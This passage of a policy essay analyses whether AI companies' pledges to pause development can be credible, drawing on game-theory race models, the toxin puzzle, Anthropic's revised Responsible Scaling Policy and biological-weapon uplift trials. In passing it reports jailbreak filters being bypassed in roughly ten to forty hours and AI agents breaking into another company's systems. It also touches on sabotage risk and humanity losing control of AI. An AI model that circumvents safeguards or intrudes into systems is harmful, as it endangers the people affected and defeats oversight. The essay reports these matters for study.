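Now suppose the company has a rival that will keep going whatever the company does. Most of the danger then remains during a pause, so pausing benefits the company by only 1 instead of 5. Making and keeping the pledge is now worth 4 − 6 + 1 = −1. Once the company has the 4, pausing would leave it 5 worse off, so the penalty for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 5 to make it pause. The company would not accept such a penalty, because it would be committing itself to a loss of 1 when making no pledge would leave it at 0.

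This is a conflict between two companies, whereas dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between one company's present and future selves. The company that decided alone wanted to bind its future self but lacked the means. A company whose rival carries on wouldn't want to be bound even if it had a perfect way to do it, because it thinks both before and after the pledge that pausing alone would leave it worse off. If both paused, each would get 3, or perhaps more, since a company loses less by pausing when no rival is overtaking it. A penalty on one of them cannot produce that result, but a pledge that applies only if the rival also stops might. Anthropic cited its rivals' conduct when it dropped its own unilateral pledge in 2026.

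A real pledge can have both problems at once. With the other numbers fixed, a binding pledge is worth making if the pause saves more than 2, and the company needs no penalty to keep it if the pause saves more than 6. Between 2 and 6, a penalty can solve the problem, but below 2 it cannot. The company may also be unsure whether the rival would follow its example. If the probability is p, the expected saving is 1 + 4p, which exceeds 2 when p is above a quarter. A company might therefore reasonably bind itself to pause first on a one-in-three chance that others will follow, though it would still regret this if they didn't.

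A company gains little by pausing alone because it bears only part of the danger it adds by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model of an AI takeoff in which three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. These figures depend on how Gan calibrated the model, but they suggest that labs acting separately could show much less restraint than they would choose together.

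### A race to be first

The best-known model of how rivalry erodes safety, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the present AI companies' pledges. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

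A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

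Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, and when everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
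| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, though they can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. More surprisingly, knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up. When enmity (e) is 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead sets a safety level of at most 0.3, because if it took more precautions, the runner-up could profitably overtake it by taking fewer. In a close race, the leader therefore takes almost no precautions.

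The model contains no promises, but one is easy to add. Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, which know nothing about their capabilities, both promise total safety. If they keep the promise, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning rises to two in three and its expected payoff to about 0.54, so each has a reason to cheat. If both cheat and reach the equilibrium, safety falls to 0.5 and each team's expected payoff falls to 0.25. Both would therefore be better off if neither could break the promise.

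The result depends on the model's assumptions, some of which are very restrictive. There is a single prize, and each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the other does. When e = 1, a team regards a disaster as no worse than coming second. Most executives presumably don't feel that way about losing to a competitor, although some may feel it about losing to a hostile government. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium when the race is particularly dangerous.

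### When rivals can respond

Companies that can watch each other may find restraint rational even without any penalty. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises steadily. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm gets further above it.

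If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even when its rival never does, so constant racing is not an equilibrium. In between, both firms race if each expects the other to race, and both keep to the safe pace if each expects the other to do so. In one numerical example, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that never slows down. The firm gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, if it slows down. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, slowing down would be the better choice.

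This weakens the argument that breaking the promise is always rational. In the middle range, a public pledge might help even with no penalty for breaking it, by changing what the rival expects. But the firms have to stay confident in each other, because a firm that begins to doubt its rival has good reason to race.

Two other results are less encouraging for a promise that must hold in a crunch. If the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that both firms prefer to keep racing, so a pause pledge is more likely to hold if it triggers early. Restraint is also harder when progress is hidden. If rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, the firm can race in secret and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, restraint may survive only if the delay before rivals find out is short.

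Fudenberg and Koh appear to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made races more dangerous. The results differ because a team that chooses once can use information only to decide how many precautions to drop, while firms that keep choosing can use it to catch cheats and retaliate. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about an ideal form of open source, in which labs publish every discovery immediately. Because no lab can get ahead, they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on.

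Real companies are more like firms that can keep revising their choice than firms that stop for good, so transparency probably helps on balance, though not at every level of trust. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rivals are rational. According to a passage quoted in Import AI (2026), faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting until its rival has definitely stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, each firm may then wait for the other, and an equilibrium in which both stop early disappears. It returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

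There is a little evidence on whether people behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe moves pay more in every round, but they add to the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

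Participants' unsafe choices depended partly on their attitudes to risk, but also on early habits, the opponent's moves and fear of falling behind. The response to the opponent fits the models, while the fear could fit either the models or the psychological explanation. In this game, though, a disaster ruins only the company that took the risks. In the real world, a careless company would also endanger its competitors, which gives it less reason to be careful.

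### Warnings that rivals don't believe

All of this assumes that companies agree on how dangerous the situation is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drops that assumption. It models two competing labs, each with a private system that gives early warning of danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

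The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Labs afraid of losing their position require too high a level of risk before they will act, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. As a rough illustration using the earlier numbers, suppose a warning doubles the estimated danger. A joint pause would now save each company 10 at a cost of 6, so it is worthwhile. But a company that paused alone would save only 2 at the same cost, so each carries on. Pausing alone would make sense only if the danger were more than six times the original estimate.

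A lab can warn its rival of a danger, but it gains if the rival slows down, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. A lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can also undermine trust in all the evidence the labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently, so a company well ahead of the others may see a danger first but be the least able to convince anyone of it.

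A pledge that depends on rivals stopping too would therefore need both an agreed trigger and evidence that each company could check. Even that might not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race and predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow it unless the disaster changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

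### The toxin puzzle

Some philosophers reject the idea that a rational agent must break a promise once it has collected the benefits. The debate is often about a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it even if you don't drink.

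By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million dollars or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this now, so it is hard to see how you can really intend to drink it, even though most people would accept a day's illness for that much money. Kavka thought that a rational person probably couldn't, since we can't form an intention just because having it would pay. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, used a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but concluded that this course is irrational and so no use to a rational player.

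The company with the pause pledge is in much the same position. The trust is the million dollars and the pause is the toxin.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen replied that the usual reasoning judges each act separately when it should judge the whole plan. Gauthier's test is whether you will do better by carrying out the plan than you would have done if you had never adopted it. Someone who drinks the toxin ends up with a million dollars and a day of illness, which is better than having neither, so it is rational to drink. McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute person makes a plan for good reasons and then treats it as settled unless something unforeseen happens. They do better than someone who can only make plans they expect to want to follow later, and they don't need external constraints, such as the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast.

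Critics answer that a good reason to adopt a plan isn't necessarily a reason to carry it out. Once the glass is in front of you, the money is yours whether or not you drink, and it seems odd to call drinking rational when everyone agrees that it can only hurt you. This objection is strong if rationality means choosing the act with the best consequences from now on. Gauthier and McClennen reject that definition, partly because people who reason that way predictably end up poorer. Neither side has a decisive argument, but a company only needs to know whether it can become the kind of agent that keeps such a promise, and whether outsiders could tell.

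Under Gauthier's test, the company that decides alone should clearly pause, because keeping the pledge leaves it with 3 and it would have had 0 without one. If the rival carries on, keeping the pledge leaves the company with −1, so the test gives it no reason to pause. Even a company that made a sensible bet on its rival following, and lost, may be free to break its pledge under the test. The test also does little against present bias, because on the day of the pause the company values the whole plan at −1.

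Outsiders also have to be able to recognise a resolute company. Kavka's billionaire can detect what you intend, so pretending doesn't work. The public can't detect a company's intentions, so a company that merely sounds resolute may be trusted just as much. But hundreds of employees may know whether the leadership is preparing for a pause or treating it as a formality, and some of them would talk. This makes a large company's intentions easier to judge than a single person's, though only if its staff feel free to speak.

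The greater difficulty is that resolve belongs to a person who remembers making the plan and accepts it as their own. A company's next chief executive may never have agreed with the pledge and can reasonably ask why they should follow somebody else's plan. Companies can partly make up for this by hiring and promoting people who take the promise seriously, and by rehearsing what they would do. If enough of the people in charge care about keeping the company's word, keeping it may be worth more than 1 to them, which is all the lone company needed. It is much harder to believe that keeping it would be worth more than 5 to them, and if a rival carries on, even Gauthier would not tell them to pause.

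## The view that rigid promises do harm

A company can do the wrong thing by keeping a bad promise. Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, now sees this as a serious danger with pledges to pause. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and he led the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the company's implied promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why he pushed for the change. He is defending his own work, and his family has a large financial stake in Anthropic, but he also saw from the inside how such a pledge affected the company.

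### Promises written in ignorance

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment "a double-edged sword". It makes the wrong action harder later on if the people who made it foresaw the future well enough, but otherwise it makes the right action harder. So people should be more reluctant to make a commitment the less sure they are that it will be good in almost any circumstances.

His main example is security. Most people read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers once the models reached certain higher capabilities. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such strong defences in that time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have much the same effect. In announcing the new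 policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

The requirement was based on what would make the risk low, without considering whether a company could do it. Karnofsky had supported that approach, assuming that companies would object to impossible targets and could revise the policy if regulation never arrived. He did not expect people to treat the policy as almost sacred.

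This is not a very good example of a promise overtaken by new facts. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that no company could secure its models against states without drastic measures, and being dismissed. If that is right, Anthropic could have foreseen the problem. Karnofsky doesn't really claim otherwise. He says the rewrite was mainly a response to design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news either.

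Rigid promises can also do harm long before they require a pause. Karnofsky worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) led Anthropic to neglect duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. The people who work on meeting these requirements are often the company's most safety-minded employees, so a badly chosen requirement takes time from their other safety work.

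He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons, not hard to change all policies". He cites the year it took him to get this revision through as evidence that Anthropic can't simply rewrite its policy whenever it likes. But that year of argument took place in fairly calm conditions, so it is weak evidence of how long a revision would take in a crunch, when the same people would have to tell good reasons from bad ones with a rival close behind.

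### When nobody can tell whether the trigger has been met

A pledge to pause when models become dangerous is useful only if someone can tell when they have. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a broadly convincing case that it is high. He expects Anthropic to be in that zone for a long time.

Anthropic's tests for biological weapons are a good example. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one test in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded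 the plans.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic gives these results:

| | Score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |
| Threshold for stronger safeguards | 70% | 2.8 times |

Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but the threshold was within its margin of error. All the participants also made critical mistakes, so even the better plans would presumably have failed. Anthropic still applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025, calling this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help.

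Nine months later, Anthropic still didn't know whether the risk was high. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, but that didn't settle the question. It had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end. The February risk report called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The report still relied on the planning exercise with Opus 4, which Anthropic had not repeated for the newer Opus 4.6.

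Even a careful experiment can leave the question open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half the participants had only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

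The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with AI did get further through the procedures and were better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. When they published in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

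Tests on a computer gave much more worrying results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. One explanation for the difference between computer and laboratory tests is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against taking comfort from this. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. Experts therefore disagree about which kind of test to believe as well as about the results.

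While the evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends on what the company does by default. Suppose its trigger is a model that doubles a novice's chance of success, and its only evidence is the laboratory trial. If it has promised to pause unless it can show that the model is below the trigger, it must pause, because the true figure could be as high as 2.62. If it has promised to pause only once it can show that the model is above the trigger, it continues, because the figure could also be as low as 0.74.

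Anthropic chose the cautious default in 2025, when that meant adding filters and security at what it considered a reasonable cost. It is unwilling to promise a pause on the same terms. This is partly reasonable, because a small chance of disaster can justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. However, the possible harm increases along with the cost. Karnofsky doesn't count novices making weapons among the worst dangers, which include humanity losing control of AI. The cautious default may therefore be most valuable when it is most expensive.

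### The pressure to find that a model is safe

When a commitment's trigger is unclear, somebody has to judge whether it has been met, and a severe penalty for saying yes makes it more tempting to say no. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and do little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. When a commenter called this a failure of governance, he replied that he meant psychological pressure, not instructions from executives.

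A decision from the policy's last weeks shows how much room it left for judgement. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had a set of research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule this out, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test could therefore no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it didn't show that it did. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

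Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The staff may well have been right, since they noted that the model couldn't manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week. But they all worked for a company with a large stake in such decisions. In its favour, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

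Karnofsky's solution is to make the consequences less severe. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and explains why it is going ahead, but a bad finding does not automatically require it to stop. He expects this to make honesty easier. The commenter objected that the policy removes the temptation by dropping the protection, and leaves the company free to release very unsafe models. The objection seems partly right, since a company that accurately reports a danger and then carries on has not made anyone safer unless the report leads somebody else to act.

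A little evidence suggests that the reports are candid. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later report raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for 11 months the company's biological-weapons filters had not covered the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. A company would not publish these things to look good, though we cannot know what it would have published under the old policy.

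Critics of flexibility worry most about motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits us. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that a developer deciding whether to pause has to weigh a sure loss against a possible catastrophe, and that the pressure to continue will distort its beliefs. Karnofsky considers the worry fair, but thinks these critics neglect the harm that bad commitments do.

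His own experience suggests that a fixed trigger doesn't prevent motivated reasoning. People who might have argued that a pause was unnecessary argue instead that the model is below the threshold. But the trigger makes their reasoning easier to check. Outsiders can question the decision about Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had chosen the figure of 0.6 and published a score above it. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

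### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky still wants companies to set themselves public targets. He thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and offers the analogy of a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record.

Karnofsky cites as a success Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The RSP required strong resistance to jailbreaks for requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap enough to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get outside companies that hosted its models to use the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Karnofsky believes they would not have managed it without something like the RSP, because everyone knew the leadership had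 publicly committed to the goal.

Some people doubt that this was much of a success. The commenter who had warned about security thought a determined attacker could still get past the filters in about ten hours. Others replied that this estimate came from an example about a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. One person who had worked on breaking the filters said that a later method for biological questions took about 40 hours, and that Anthropic had since fixed the weakness. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the work deserved so much of the company's attention.

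By contrast, Karnofsky found that the requirements for much more capable models didn't motivate staff. They seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots or make small improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. The new policy replaces them with a published "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic reports its progress towards these goals but does not promise to delay a model if it misses them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure.

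However, a company that chooses its own goals can choose easy ones. One of Anthropic's first goals was to launch some "moonshot" research projects on security. Less than six weeks after publishing the policy, the company announced that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. That was a sensible next step, but the original goal only required the company to start the projects. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces the roadmap or the risk reports to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare what different companies publish, so that a careful report from one puts pressure on the rest. He says the amount of pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI.

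The larger difficulty is that an achievable target may not be a safe one. Karnofsky doesn't claim that either version of the policy could keep the risk low without regulation. He wants to reduce the risk as much as possible for a given cost to the business, and he thinks modest improvements are worth having. But if disaster is almost certain without a dramatic improvement in safety, modest improvements achieve very little and only a pause would help much. Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and his critics is about whether modest improvements would meaningfully reduce the risk, and no test of a present-day model can settle that.

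### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's main argument against promising to pause alone is that its rivals would keep going. It writes that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that they all hold back.

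He also thinks a pause could damage the case for regulation. He expects that if Anthropic stopped while the evidence was unclear, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. When the predicted danger did not appear, people would remember that the company had raised a false alarm. A company that is winning can call for everyone to slow down without seeming to do so because it is behind.

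Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They say a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect.

They have a good point that rivals may dismiss a warning as self-serving, whereas a company that gives up a lot by stopping first is unlikely to be bluffing. But stopping only shows that the company is sincere, and Karnofsky fears that people would think it sincere but wrong. To convince them, the company would need evidence that others could check. For instance, OpenAI paused for two weeks in July 2026 after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and a break-in is harder to dismiss than a test score.

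This makes a trigger hard to design. An early pause, made while the evidence is still ambiguous, is the least likely to persuade anyone. But Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms suggested that restraint is more likely to last if it starts early, before the leader has gone far past what is safe. If both points are right, a company that waits for convincing evidence may be too late to stop the race, while one that doesn't wait may be stopping alone.

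Karnofsky's prediction also depends on the politics of early 2026, when he saw little support for strict regulation. By the autumn, the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and a company that paused alone might have been received much better. That shift counts against his forecast if we apply it to the whole year, but it supports his broader argument that nobody could have written the right conditions into a policy in advance.

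He does think a lone pause could be the right choice in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them. He will not commit to it because he has very little confidence that he could define those circumstances precisely enough. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement to its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but the statement gives rivals and governments no particular reason to expect a pause or plan for one.

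Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the old policy's escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they think was the best option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw less to lose in dropping the pledge than some other critics did.

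Their approval is limited because they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

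### How much freedom to leave

A company can choose something between a rigid pledge and complete freedom. *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, a 2006 paper by the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, models a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person may also have a real need for the money later, which nobody else can verify. A strict savings plan would stop them from meeting that need, while complete freedom would let them give in to temptation and call it a need. The paper shows that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave the person free to decide whether to save more.

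The same model can describe a company that divides its effort between safety, s, and building more capable AI, c, where the two shares add up to 1:

value when calm = θ ln c + ln s

value under pressure = θ ln c + β ln s

Here θ is how urgent the capabilities work really is, which might be high if a reckless rival is close. The company learns θ only when the time comes, and outsiders never learn it. The company gives safety a weight of 1 when it is calm and β when it is under pressure. Because of the logarithms (ln), each extra bit of effort on either task adds less than the one before.

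Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The best fixed rule is then to spend 50% of the company's effort on safety whatever happens. The best minimum is 41% if β is 0.6 and 46% if β is 0.3. The table shows how much worse each rule is, on average, than always making the choice that the calm company would want:

| | Mild pressure (β = 0.6) | Strong pressure (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
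| Complete freedom | 0.058 | 0.308 |
| Fixed share of 50% | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Best minimum | 0.026 | 0.063 |

When pressure distorts the company's judgement only mildly, the rigid rule does almost twice as much harm as having no rule, as Karnofsky would expect. His critics are right when the distortion is strong, because having no rule then does nearly three times as much harm as the rigid rule. The minimum does the least harm in both cases. It is less demanding than the fixed share because it has to leave room for real emergencies.

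Anthropic's new policy has roughly this form, since the company promises to keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do and leaves itself free to decide the rest. But the best minimum in the example constrains a company in 57% of cases under mild pressure and 82% under strong pressure. A promise to keep existing safeguards will probably constrain Anthropic much less often. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would be closer to the kind of minimum that works best in the model. A minimum of this kind can't replace a pause, though, if training the next model is itself dangerous.

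Another option is to keep the strict rule but let the company break it if it accepts a penalty. The political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed this idea for monetary policy in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who is tougher on inflation than it is, and it incurs a penalty if it overrules the banker. If the penalty is neither too high nor too low, the government would accept it to respond to a severe economic shock, but not to give in to ordinary political temptations. The banker knows this and gives way in a severe shock, so the government never has to overrule the banker.

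The earlier example of a pause pledge shows how this could work for an AI company. The company gained 1 by breaking the pledge if a pause would remove most of the danger, and 5 if a rival carried on regardless. If the penalty for using the escape clause were 3, the company would pause in the first case and continue in the second. Nobody else would have to verify its reasons, because it would accept the penalty only when continuing was worth more than 3.

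The old RSP's escape clause carried no such penalty. It did require Anthropic to make a case to the US government for regulation, but Karnofsky thinks that if the company had used the clause in a political climate like that of early 2026, nobody would have been alarmed or done anything. He thinks other developers would just have learned that they could drop such commitments when they became inconvenient. If he is right, the clause would need a real penalty for using it, such as a large payment or a temporary loss of control over the decision.

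Even then, the penalty for breaking a promise can only separate emergencies from temptations if the company gains more by breaking it in an emergency. That is plausible for a government tempted to allow slightly higher inflation before an election. In an AI crunch, staying ahead could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company might accept almost any penalty to do so, whether or not there was an emergency.

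## The view that promises hold when breaking them is made costly or impossible

People who think advance commitments can work mostly rely on commitment devices, such as penalties, and worry less about whether the company is sincere.

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for such devices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has to believe it will fight. Promises can work in the same way. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim sincerely promises to keep quiet, but both of them know he will have no reason to once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if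 he talked.

Companies routinely bind themselves by signing contracts they can be sued for breaking. Schelling pointed out that the law gives corporations a right to be sued, which helps them because few people would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they couldn't take it to court. A policy that an AI company merely publishes on its website is not a contract, so outsiders usually can't sue over a change to it.

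Schelling proposed splitting a promise into small pieces when no court can enforce it. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever goes second is tempted to keep the money. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and anyone who cheats loses the rest of the deal. Two AI companies could similarly agree to pause for a week at a time, though this would work only if neither could gain a decisive lead by cheating before the other noticed.

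### Ulysses and his crew

The political theorist Jon Elster did much to turn the story of Ulysses into a theory of self-binding. Ulysses could safely hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, because he was tied to the mast and his crew had orders to ignore any plea for release. Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. Anger can be a reason, when people bind themselves so that they won't act on it, or a device, when they commit themselves to anger to get their way.

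Elster adds that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears. The ropes would have been little use if the crew had heard the song too. People who hold someone to a promise therefore need to be free of the temptation themselves, which is a problem for a board whose members own shares in the company.

Being tied to the mast makes it impossible to break the promise. Other devices leave that possible but penalize it. Schelling described a clinic in Denver where cocaine users could deposit a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would mail if a random test found the drug. A doctor might address the letter to the board that licensed him. A promiser can also hand the decision to someone else, as governments do with central banks, or promise so publicly that a breach would lose them trust they need. The mildest device is to decide in advance on an exact response to a specific cue, in the hope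 of acting before having second thoughts.

Each device helps with some of the reasons why promises fail:

| | Leaders want different things under pressure | Breaking the promise has become rational | The promise was a mistake | New people are in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | Helps | Helps | Does harm | Helps |
| Attach a penalty | Helps if large enough | Helps if large enough | Does harm, unless they can afford to pay | Helps if the organisation has to pay |
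| Hand over the decision | Helps if the other party is calm | Helps if the other party gains nothing from a breach | Helps | Helps until they replace the other party |
| Stake a reputation | Helps a little | Helps if future trust is worth more than the breach | Depends on whether people accept the excuse | Helps a little |
| Fix a response to a cue | Helps a little | Doesn't help | Does slight harm | Helps only if the new people learn the plan |

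Giving the decision to someone else is the only device that does much to correct a mistaken promise, because that person can notice that the facts have changed. Reputation may fail when the stakes are highest, because a company that expects control of a world-changing technology to be settled within the next year may not care much what people think of it afterwards.

### What happens when people can bind themselves

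Some of the best evidence on strong commitment devices comes from an experiment at the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, and the bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new savings account called SEED. Customers picked a date or a target amount and could not withdraw anything until they reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so it offered little beyond the restriction and the encouragement to set a goal. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened one.

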